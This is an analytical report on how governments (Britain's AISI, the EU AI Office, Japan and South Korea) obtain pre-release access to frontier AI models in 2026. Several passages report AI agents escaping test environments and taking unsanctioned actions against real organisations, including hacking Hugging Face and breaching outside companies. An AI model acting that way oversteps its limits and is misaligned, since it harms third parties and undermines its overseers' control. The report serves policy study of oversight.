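Some later accounts present the request as the reason Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that a White House order in September prompted the restriction. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) dates the White House decision to late September and says Anthropic acted after it. That sequence is impossible, because the model had already been out for three weeks by then.

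The request could still be the cause if ONCD made it, or something like it, well before Politico learned of it. The senior US official described US-first review as "our policy with every new frontier model", which suggests a standing arrangement. Anthropic also said in its announcement, as Stan quotes it, that Mythos 5.1 was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was coordinating with the US government to add domestic and international partners. From the day the model launched, therefore, the government had some part in deciding who received it. It is unknown whether anyone in the government had mentioned AISI by then.

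A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, which came two days after Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1. A ban on British testing before launch would have prevented this, but a rule that American agencies test first would have allowed it if they had finished with Astra in time.

Anthropic may also have had its own reason to hesitate. On 4 August AISI disclosed that Mythos 5 had misbehaved during its cyber tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately left internet access on, as was then their practice, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. A developer might be reluctant to send the next model, again without its cyber safeguards, to the same laboratory, and might also resent the publicity.

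But IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not explain its decision or link it to those findings. Anthropic was also in a weak position to object. ITPro reports that the company had admitted, before AISI's report, that agents had escaped its test environments and breached other organisations. About a month after AISI's disclosure, OpenAI gave AISI the first model that OpenAI had rated "Critical" for cyber danger.

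Anthropic most likely left AISI out because it was agreeing its list of recipients with the US government, whether or not ONCD had yet asked about AISI in particular. According to the Financial Times, British officials suspected this too and saw the company as falling into line with the administration. If Anthropic left AISI out without a specific request, the fourth premise is stronger than it looks, because Washington would not always need to ask.

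AISI lost less access than the headlines suggested. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) explains that the two are the same model with different safeguards, and Fable 5.1 was available to everyone. AISI could therefore study the underlying model from 1 September, but only with the public safeguards in place, because it lacked access to the less restricted Mythos 5.1.

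### The "second" refusal, and the other developers

Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, describes the September events as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for testing. The first model was Mythos 5.1. The second appears to be Claude Opus 5.5, since Kelly ties the White House request to the models that Anthropic and OpenAI released on 22 September.

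That connection is doubtful. Neither company confirmed it, and the headline says only that they "could" withhold models. All three models were public when Politico published its story, so AISI could already use the ordinary versions. AISI may well not have had access to Opus 5.5 before its launch, but the only documented refusal is the one over Mythos 5.1.

No report names a model that OpenAI withheld from AISI. The company gave the institute GPT-6 Astra before the request became public and GPT-6.2 Astra after the reversal. It is unknown whether it also shared GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna.

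Google DeepMind's part is even less clear. Politico named only OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Butcher's summary of the Telegraph's report on the reversal, the administration also restored access to Google DeepMind's unreleased models, which implies that something had interrupted it. But nobody has reported that Google DeepMind received a request or that AISI missed a Gemini model that month, so the Telegraph may simply have listed every developer the new permission covered.

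### Can a developer say no?

According to the administration, Anthropic refused a White House request once, over Fable 5 in June, and the export controls followed. Any developer that receives a request now knows this, so a request can carry much of the force of an order even though compliance is legally voluntary.

The threat of an export control aimed at AISI alone is weak, because such a control would be hard to justify under the regulations that the Commerce Department used in June. But to prove this, a developer would have to take its own government to court over a foreign tester that pays it nothing. OpenAI delayed wider sales of its newest model by some weeks when the White House asked. A developer that kept a model from AISI for the same period would lose only some expert testing and some goodwill in London, so it should be more willing to comply.

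Developers can still bargain over how long a request lasts. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6, and its complaints may have helped keep the delay short. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have bargained on AISI's behalf. Both declined to comment to reporters on the September request.

The fourth premise is therefore well supported for short-term requests that are easy to grant. Nobody has tested it with a request to exclude a foreign institute for a year, which would deprive a developer of more testing and be harder to defend to its foreign customers.

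### Why Washington asked

The senior US official gave Politico two reasons, that "they're American companies" and that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared new models with partners.

The security reason makes some sense for models that can find flaws in software. American agencies can use such a model to find weaknesses in their own systems, and they would like to fix them before more people have the model. AISI is very unlikely to attack those systems, but it had just had an accident, and each additional holder of a version without safeguards adds some risk of theft or accident.

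The same reason is much less convincing for a model that is about to go on sale. Once the developer releases it, millions of people can use it, although with safeguards, so making one British laboratory wait a few weeks does little to protect American systems. AISI might even help protect them, since the British and American governments use much of the same software.

The claim that this was the policy for every new frontier model is also hard to reconcile with the record if it means that AISI had to wait until after release. The institute had access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their launch in June, and to GPT-6 Astra before its launch in September. The claim could be true if it means only that American agencies examined the models first.

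Critics suspected protectionism. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called the loss of Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come", The Next Web reports. He thinks a British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years is "unserious". The official's remark about American companies supports the suspicion of protectionism, because it would apply equally to a model with no hacking ability.

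Politics could also have played a part. At the United Nations in September the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue common safety standards. Trump met him in New York two days before Politico's story. According to Kommersant, Trump has said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. But if the request was a punishment for British ambitions, the timing of its withdrawal is odd, because the Telegraph reported the reversal the day before Narayan, the AI minister, was due to say in a speech that developers could not be left to regulate themselves.

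The American lawyer Preston Byrne blamed Britain's online speech rules for the wait and called the country "the global leader in censorship". No official is known to have given those rules as a reason.

The facts fit an administration that values testing and wants it for itself first better than they fit a hostile one. The White House had just finished designing its own testing process, and it asked for a delay rather than a ban, then gave way quite quickly. The drawback for the Americans is that CAISI may not be the best tester to put first. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said that AISI has more capacity overall, and called its exclusion from the Mythos 5.1 tests a "worrying precedent".

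### Why Washington stopped asking

AISI and its ministers avoided a public quarrel. Its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model. When asked about Mythos 5.1 before the request became public, the Cabinet Office had said that AISI still worked closely with industry, "including Anthropic", and would keep testing the most advanced models. The Telegraph reported that Narayan lobbied the administration privately and that this brought about the reversal.

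Narayan's lobbying probably helped, although this account also suits the British government. Lobbying cannot be the whole explanation, since Britain also lobbied in June and got nothing. The June request was much larger, because it would have exempted British nationals and companies from an export control. In September Britain wanted an exception for a single institute, and the White House could grant it without undoing a legal order.

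The administration's general attitude may also have been changing. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) notes that on 9 October Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. If the administration had begun to worry about such incidents, it would have had more use for another team of experts looking for them.

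On 1 October AISI published details of recent security changes to its tests, and Anthropic says the institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests. No report connects these changes with the reversal ten days later, but they would have made the request harder to defend on security grounds.

The Telegraph described a change of policy. No reversal would have been needed if American agencies had finished reviewing the models that concerned them, because the developers could then have shared those models under the original terms.

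According to The Straits Times, the new policy lets developers give the British government early access without coming into conflict with the administration. It doesn't require them to, and the White House has published nothing that would stop it from making the same request again. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment on the reversal.

### When a delay amounts to a ban

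The White House asked for a delay. Whether a foreign tester can tolerate one depends on how much time is left before launch. If a developer gives US agencies a model 30 days before release, as envisaged in the June order, and keeps to its launch date, AISI would receive the model after those agencies finish and have only the remaining days to test it before launch.

| Length of US review | Time left for AISI | What AISI could do before launch |
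|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 20 days | Test, report a weakness and check the repair |
| 20 days | 10 days | Test and report, but probably not check a repair |
| 26 days | 4 days | Run one set of tests prepared in advance |
| 30 days | None | Nothing |

The first row allows for SecureBio's examination of GPT-6.2 Astra, which took 18 days from first access to final report. The third row matches the four days AISI took to run its hardest cyber range on the same model. An American review that used the whole 30 days would therefore in effect ban British testing before release, even if everyone involved meant it only as a delay.

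The developer could restore AISI's testing time by letting both institutes test at once, roughly as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025. It could also postpone the launch until AISI had finished, but a company racing its competitors has little reason to do that for a foreign tester that cannot require it.

Models that never go on general release create a different problem, because no launch date ends the wait. Anthropic said it would extend Mythos 5.1 to international partners "as quickly as possible". When The Telegraph published its story, American organisations had been using the model for 40 days. By early December Anthropic had a newer public model, Fable 5.2. If AISI received Mythos 5.1 only then, it would be assessing a model that Anthropic had already surpassed. The EU's cybersecurity agency was in a similar position when it began testing Mythos 5 around 10 September, about nine days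 after Anthropic had released the successor.

### What AISI has tested since

| Model | Release | Known AISI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September (restricted) | None published by 26 October |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Before release |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | None published by 26 October |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | None published by 26 October |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | Before release, from 10 to 13 November |

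AISI published its first findings on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, in the middle of the 17 days, so the request did not stop it from publishing what it already knew. It had done that testing before the model's release, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) dates to 3 September, so the findings do not show that it still had early access when they appeared.

GPT-6.2 Astra is better evidence that the reversal was real. AISI tested it a month after The Telegraph's story and several days before the public could use it. AISI reports that OpenAI also let it run the model with the cyber safeguards disabled, so the institute had kept the depth of its access as well as the timing. The test would also have been possible under US-first review, however, if American agencies had finished by 10 November.

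Anthropic and AISI are still working together, and on 23 October each published its own investigation of the Mythos 5 incident. But Mythos 5 dates from June, and by October Anthropic had released two newer sets of models. When the Financial Times reported the exclusion from Mythos 5.1, The Next Web suggested that Anthropic's next frontier launch would show whether the exclusion was an exception. AISI's list of publications up to 26 October includes no test of any Anthropic model newer than Mythos 5 or of a new Gemini model.

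It is quite possible that AISI has tested Opus 5.5 without publishing the results, because the British government refuses to say which models the institute can use, and the institute often takes weeks to write up its results. It published 25 days after the launch of GPT-6 Astra and 14 days after the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra. By 26 October, Opus 5.5 had been public for only 34 days.

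## The European Union's legal power to evaluate models

In September the British government had to lobby for AISI's access to new models because it had no legal power to demand it. The European Commission, however, can demand access to a frontier model and fine a developer that refuses, under the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024. This power mostly begins when a model goes on the European market, which is usually too late for early access. It therefore does little to refute the argument's second premise, that foreign institutes have no enforceable right to test the most capable models before release.

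### From a question to a fine

The Commission exercises these powers through its AI Office. They cover general-purpose models, with extra rules for those that pose "systemic risk", including the frontier models. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Since 2 August 2025, developers of these models have had to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. The Commission could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026.

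The European Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, and may use its formal powers if these are not enough. Developers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so it should at least hear about a new model before the public does.

The first formal step is a request for documents or information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, the request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or misleading answer. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the enforcement system, because without reliable information the AI Office cannot judge whether a developer is complying.

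Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The office can do this to check whether the developer is following the rules, but only if the developer's answers to formal requests were insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk to the Union, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts set up under the Act. Article 92 does not require a request for information before a risk investigation, so the office could move faster if a model seemed dangerous.

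If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the European Commission can ask the developer to reduce that risk. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act also lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer offers commitments of its own, the Commission can make them binding.

The Act calls all of these "requests", but a developer that ignores one risks a fine. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a developer that fails to provide access to a model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with an annual turnover of €30 billion could therefore be fined up to €900 million for refusing. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its side, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

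This procedure could easily take longer than a model stays at the frontier, since the developer gets at least 21 days just to answer the preliminary findings. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, allows faster action. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a developer appears to have broken the rules, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings.

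### How much of a model the Commission could see

The July regulation also lets the Commission request much more access than OpenAI or Anthropic has described giving AISI. The Commission can ask for the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. It can also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer must remove technical limits that would seriously impede the evaluation, presumably including safeguards that block dangerous requests.

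The Commission can require a developer to switch off logging, so that the company cannot record what the testers do. AISI has no such right, so when it sends prompts to a model on a developer's servers, the developer may be able to learn which dangers most worry the British government.

But the Commission has few people to use this access. Pisonero Hernández, writing for Agence Europe, reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, while AISI has more than a hundred technical experts. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, announced a call for proposals to expand the EU's evaluation capacity, especially in cybersecurity. The aim is to have it operational by 2027 (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen*).

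Until then the Commission can appoint outside experts. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. The precaution is sensible, but the testers who know frontier models best are often the ones developers have recently hired.

### When a model is on the European market

Most of a developer's duties depend on "placing on the market". The law firm Freshfields explains that this means making a model available in the Union for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Selling access through an API (an interface that lets other software use the model) counts, as does putting the model in a chatbot or offering it for download. Every example in the Commission's final guidelines specifies the European market, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI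 Models* (2025), so a launch in the United States alone would not trigger these duties.

An unreleased model may not count as a "general-purpose AI model" under the AI Act. The definition, as quoted in Springlex's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The power to demand access applies only to general-purpose AI models, so a developer could argue that the Commission has nothing to evaluate yet.

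| Situation | Is the model on the EU market? | Can the Commission demand access? |
|---|---|---|
| In development, with no outside users | No | Probably not |
| In use inside the company | Disputed | Possibly |
| Restricted release that includes European customers | Probably | Probably |
| Restricted release to American organisations only | Probably not | Perhaps, if a version of the same model is on sale in Europe |
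| General release everywhere | Yes | Yes |
| General release everywhere except Europe | No | Perhaps, if a version of the same model is on sale in Europe |

The exception for versions of the same model could give the AI Office roughly the access that AISI lost when Anthropic left it out of the Mythos 5.1 launch. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat anything a developer does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Since Fable 5.1 is on general release and shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.1, the Commission could argue that the underlying model is on the European market and demand access to it without the public safeguards.

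The same reasoning could apply to some models before release. If a developer builds a new version from the same training run as a model it already sells in Europe, the Commission could claim the right to examine the new version too. The developer would reply that the new version is exempt because it is still in testing. The Commission is not known to have tried either argument, and neither would help with a model from a new training run, where the largest jumps in ability are likely.

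A developer's internal use of a model may also bring it under the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the rules can apply to a model used for internal processes if those processes are essential to a product or service for others, or affect people's rights in the Union. A developer that relied on an unreleased model to run its European service might meet this test. The evaluation group Apollo Research argues more broadly that the Act applies once a company deploys an AI system internally, or once anyone in the EU uses the system's output, which could include the company's own European staff.

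If Apollo is right, the Commission could examine some models in the weeks or months when a company's employees use them but the public cannot. A company could avoid such an examination by keeping a new model and its output inside its American offices until launch. It could also delay the European launch, as developers have sometimes done with other products.

### The research exemption

The main obstacle to testing before release is a clause that excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a model or system goes on the market or into service. A separate exemption covers models made solely for scientific research. European lawmakers wanted to avoid regulating experiments, but frontier models can now do damage during an experiment, which has led to a dispute over what the exemption covers.

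In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a cyber test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). All these incidents happened during testing, so a strict reading of the exemption would prevent the Commission from investigating them.

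Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, defended the strict reading to Euronews (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). He said the law "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping from tests. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an escaped agent into service.

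A Commission official, speaking anonymously, said that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. The official thought the Hugging Face case qualified because the company has customers in Europe. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Regulators could also rely on the developer's duty to assess risks. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

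Scannell's reading fits the wording better, since an accident during a test is still part of the test. But the Commission has a good practical point, because it would be strange if a European company had less protection from an American model just because the developer had not meant to release it. A court would probably have to settle the question.

However, the official conceded, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," which is when an institute needs early access. Even if the Commission wins the dispute, it will be able to investigate a model that has already escaped, which is different from examining one beforehand to see whether it might.

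According to Lexis+, a legal database, the Commission considers certain obligations, including notification, to arise earlier, during development. Virkkunen has said that under the Act, advanced models "must be evaluated" before they go on the EU market. This is true, but the developer has to do the evaluating. The Act does not require the AI Office to test every model first, or developers to wait for its approval.

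The second premise therefore holds for the European Union in most cases, though less securely than for Britain. The Commission has an enforceable right to test a model that is on sale in Europe, but its right to test a model before it goes on sale is arguable at best.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act states developers' duties in general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns them into more specific commitments for companies that sign it. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission accepts the Code as a way to demonstrate compliance, and companies that do not sign must demonstrate it in some other way.

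The Code's safety chapter asks signatories to test their most advanced models themselves and to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate them too. Signatories can skip the outside evaluation if the model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if they have looked for suitable evaluators and found none. After release, signatories are also supposed to give outside evaluators free access to the most capable versions of these models and to the versions with the fewest safeguards.

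This gives developers a legal reason to value outside testing, including AISI's. But the Code does not entitle any particular institute to do the testing. An American developer could presumably meet the commitment with American evaluators alone, so US-first review would not necessarily breach it.

Signatories also promise the AI Office a detailed report on each model's risks, evaluations and safeguards. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but a company acting in good faith can send the full version up to 15 business days later if it provides an interim one. The report is the developer's own account of its model, though the AI Office can use it to decide whether to demand access.

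Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI signed the EU's code of practice. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, as PPC Land reported, and no Chinese developer was on the Commission's initial list. The companies whose models AISI most wants to test have therefore all made these commitments to the EU, and the commitments are more specific than anything in the companies' published memoranda with Britain.

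The Code can also be a reason to keep a model away from outsiders. GGI, a network of law and accounting firms, points out that guidance on reducing systemic risk suggests staged access, vetted users and limits on public release, which is how Anthropic handled Mythos. Anthropic could cite that guidance to explain why it restricted access to the model, which most Europeans could not use.

### How the EU got Mythos

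In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to AISI but to no EU body. The Commission could not yet use its enforcement powers, and it was doubtful whether a model in such a limited release was on the European market. The Commission therefore negotiated with Anthropic, which offered ENISA access after weeks of talks. The June export controls cut off that access within days.

Virkkunen said that requests for information "and, where necessary, access to models will become mandatory" in August. On 10 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, announced that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 "following our constructive engagement with Anthropic", according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Selected partners had been using the model since June, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful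 model, three months later* (2026).

Regnier was describing a negotiation, and nothing in the announcement suggests that the Commission had made a formal demand. The Act gives its evaluation powers to the Commission and the AI Office, and ENISA could use those powers only on their behalf.

The EU's new powers may still have helped ENISA get access, which came 39 days after they took effect and 17 days after the Commission sent developers its first formal questions. A company that expects the Commission to regulate it for years has a good reason to cooperate with other EU bodies. But Anthropic was still coordinating foreign access with the US government when the export controls ended, which explains the timing about as well.

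OpenAI's behaviour also suggests that the Act was not decisive. Regnier said ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, which had been public for only a week. OpenAI and Anthropic were subject to the same European law, but only Anthropic's models had been under an American export control.

The EU had less success than Britain in getting access to Mythos, even though it had a law to rely on while Britain depended on goodwill. Months before ENISA began its tests, AISI had examined both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. The EU's legal power starts only in August, so it cannot explain the failure to get access in April, but the comparison shows that in the first half of 2026 technical reputation helped an institute more than the prospect of enforcement.

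### Questions to developers, and possible investigations

The Commission first used its new powers on 24 August, when it sent developers letters titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were less simple than the title suggested and included additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk.

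*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Most of these may have been about copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* says that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, but only some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety. Virkkunen explained that the Commission had already been in close contact with others.

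The safety questions covered how developers protect their models from theft, how they monitor use after release and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators. It could learn from the answers whether American developers treat European testers worse than American ones, but it has not published the answers.

In October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's escapes, the German news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The demand matters legally because the Commission can evaluate a model to check compliance only if the answers to its formal requests are inadequate. Inadequate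 documents that a company volunteers do not meet that condition.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or delay them until January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers. Stanciuc reported no change on 6 December.

A formal investigation would not in itself give the AI Office access to a model. Under the July regulation, opening proceedings is a step towards a possible fine, and the Commission has a separate power to evaluate models, which it can use before or after opening proceedings. This power most distinguishes the EU from Britain, but four months after it took effect, no one had reported a formal demand for access to any model.

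This may be because the Commission was still building its testing capacity, and because regulators usually ask for documents before they ask for anything harder to provide. In its July action plan on AI and cybersecurity, the European Commission (2026) promised to increase the EU's capacity to evaluate frontier AI before its release. The Council of the EU conceded in a July text on AI and cybersecurity that such capabilities come mainly from outside the Union. But the Commission's plan does not remove the research exemption, so testing before release would still depend largely on developers' cooperation.

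### Pressure from Washington

The US government was objecting to European digital rules long before the Commission could enforce this part of the AI Act. In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum that raised the possibility of tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and regulations affecting American technology companies. In April Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the Code of Practice, then a draft.

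In August 2025 Trump said that countries with digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory would face higher tariffs and restrictions on exports of American technology and chips. A Commission spokesperson answered that the EU and its members had a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on their own territory.

That November, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, suggested that the EU could get lower steel and aluminium tariffs if it changed its digital rules. Virkkunen replied that the rules did not discriminate against American companies. In December the US trade representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral AI among the possible targets. The Commission again said that its rules applied equally to everyone operating in the EU.

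Most of these complaints concerned taxes, online content and competition law. None was about a demand to test a model, because the Commission could not yet make one. The Code appeared three months after the American letter, and the enforcement powers took effect on schedule. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing other parts of the Act, but European companies had wanted a delay too. The threats have not stopped the EU from acquiring its powers, though they may have made it more cautious about using them.

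The threat to restrict technology exports is the one most relevant to testing. If the Commission demanded the weights of an American model, Washington could respond by restricting the supply of that model to Europe, causing the loss of access that the Commission was trying to prevent. A demand limited to testing a model on the developer's servers would be harder to portray as a threat to American security.

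The Act would help European testers more if the American government asked a developer to withhold a model than if it ordered the developer to do so. If the White House asked a developer to keep a model already on sale in Europe from the AI Office, as it asked developers to keep new models from AISI in September, American law would not require the developer to comply. But the developer could be fined up to 3% of its turnover if it refused the Commission. The possible fine would give it a strong reason to decline the White House's request, and an excuse for doing so.

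An export control would put the same developer in a much worse position, because it would have to either break American law and risk criminal prosecution or break European law and risk a fine. It would almost certainly obey American law. The Commission would then have to decide whether to fine a company for following its own government's orders. The Act requires fines to be proportionate, and the company could challenge the fine in court. Even if the court upheld it, the AI Office would still lack access to the model.

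## Access for institutes in Japan, South Korea and Singapore

South Korea has neither early access to American models, as Britain does, nor a legal right to access, as the European Union does. Britain has no legal right to its early access, and the European Union's right mostly begins too late. By August 2026 South Korea's AI Safety Institute had evaluated 42 models, none of them before release, according to ministry figures in Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026). Japan's institute is not known to have tested an American model before release either, although Japan's government and some of its banks received Anthropic's Mythos in June.

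### Agreements with American developers

OpenAI and Anthropic have each signed agreements on AI safety in both Japan and South Korea.

| Parties | Date | Subject | Early access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's institute and Anthropic | 29 October 2025 | How companies evaluate their models | Not mentioned |
| Japan's institute and OpenAI | 29 May 2026 | Evaluation, benchmarks and cybersecurity | Not mentioned |
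| South Korea's institute and OpenAI | 16 June 2026 | Methods and benchmarks for high-risk fields | Not mentioned |
| South Korea's science ministry and Anthropic | 17 June 2026 | Evaluating models and agents, cyber threats | Not mentioned |

The public accounts of these agreements are summaries and news reports, and a full text may contain further commitments. The accounts don't state whether the agreements are binding, but memoranda of this kind normally are not.

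The Japan AI Safety Institute's first agreement, with Anthropic, provides for an exchange of information and best practices on ways "for companies to evaluate" what their models can do and what risks they pose (*米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。*, 2025). Its agreement with OpenAI is even looser and aims to "explore opportunities for cooperation", mainly by exchanging views (*米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました。*, 2026). The institute's list of its international work, *活動(International)*, shows no agreement with any other developer as of August 2026.

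South Korea's institute and OpenAI agreed to share evaluation methods and to develop tests that reflect Korean language and society. The technology news site DigitalToday reports that they left the specific tasks and schedule for later talks.

Anthropic's agreement with the Korean science ministry comes closest to actual testing. According to DigitalToday, it includes attempts to make autonomous AI agents misbehave, and the company and the Korean institute agreed to cooperate on safety evaluations. Digital Watch's *Anthropic and South Korea partner on AI safety and cybersecurity* adds that these include Korean-language evaluations. But Anthropic signed during the June export controls, when it would have needed a licence to give the Korean institute either of its two newest models.

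A safeguard that works in English may fail in Korean, and British or American testers could easily miss the failure. This would be a good reason for a developer to give the Korean institute access before a launch so that it can test in Korean. However, the institute can do much of this testing on the public version, and the accounts of the agreement do not say that it will get any other access.

These agreements were also part of Anthropic's expansion in Asia. According to Anthropic, it signed the Japanese agreement the week it opened its Tokyo office. It announced the Korean agreement and its new Seoul office in the same post (Anthropic, 2026). Agreeing to share methods is an easy way to please a government in a new market. Early access would take more work, since the company would have to prepare special versions of a model and have staff answer testers' questions shortly before a launch.

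An institute may still have access even if the terms of its agreement are vague. Britain's memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic did not promise models either, but AISI was receiving them. South Korea's ministry has said that the country's institute had done no testing before release. The Japanese government is not known to have made a similar statement, so its institute could have seen an unreleased model without the public knowing.

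### Testing after release

The Korean institute has tested 42 models, and some of this testing covers their ability to carry out cyber-attacks. Its total is higher than the figure of more than 30 that AISI gave for its own work at the end of 2025. The totals are a poor guide to the quality of the work, since a model can take an afternoon or several months to test, but they suggest that South Korea's problem is not simply a lack of testing.

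The 42 models include Korean ones, which the institute had not tested before release either. The US government does not control when Korean companies give the institute access to their models, so American pressure cannot fully explain the lack of early testing. South Korea had no domestic procedure for such testing, and the ministry did not answer when Money Today asked whether it would introduce one.

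The ministry emphasises that its institute publishes evaluations of commercial models, such as Kanana, made by the Korean company Kakao. It said that few other governments do this and that Britain had carried out only two joint projects with the United States. That count leaves out the many evaluations Britain's AISI has published of its own.

Japan's institute has taken part in joint testing exercises with other members of the international network, and reports on the second and third exercises appeared in July 2025. Institutes use these exercises to compare their methods on models that are already public, which is good training but doesn't give them early access to new models.

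Singapore's institute belongs to the same network and co-hosted an event with Japan's at one of the network's meetings, according to a presentation by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026). It is unclear whether Singapore's institute gets unreleased models. Its membership does not settle this, because Britain's institute gets them while South Korea's, also a member, does not.

American interference can affect even an institute without early access that tests only public models. The public also lost access to Fable 5 under the June order, so an institute that had planned to start its tests in the second week after the launch would have had nothing to test.

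### How Japan got Mythos

AISI had received Mythos in April to judge its safety, but Japan wanted the model to find weaknesses in its own banks and government systems before an attacker with a similar model did.

Masaaki Taira, a former digital minister, said in Adnkronos' *Japan’s Mythos Response “Must Involve Big Tech”* that the governing party drew up an emergency proposal after reading that American officials had discussed the danger with Anthropic and financial institutions. The party decided to start with finance, which it considered an especially likely target.

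On 12 May, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, that the Japanese government and Japanese companies would get access to Anthropic's Mythos within two weeks, according to Katayama's account in Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon*. The next day, the business newspaper Nikkei named the companies as the banking arms of Mitsubishi UFJ, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho, according to Reuters' *Japan's megabanks set to access Anthropic's Mythos as soon as this month* (2026).

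Three weeks later, on 2 June, Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries access to Mythos. Katayama confirmed that the Japanese government and several financial institutions were among them. She said Japan had been asking for the model and was "very grateful", according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*.

A finance minister learned about a private company's product from the American Treasury a month before the first export controls and two months before reports that the White House was approving Anthropic's partners. Bessent may only have been passing on good news, but his involvement suggests that the US government already had some influence over which foreigners received the model.

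| Possible recipient in Japan | Access to Mythos, June 2026 |
|---|---|
| The national government | Yes, but no public account names the ministry or agency |
| The three largest banks | Expected in May; the June announcements do not name them |
| Other financial institutions | "Several" received it, without names |
| Power, water and other critical industries | The government would not say |
| The Japan AI Safety Institute | Not established |

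The National Cybersecurity Office is the most likely user of Mythos within the Japanese government. Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026) reports that the office was to work with companies to repair software, but does not say that the office itself would run the model.

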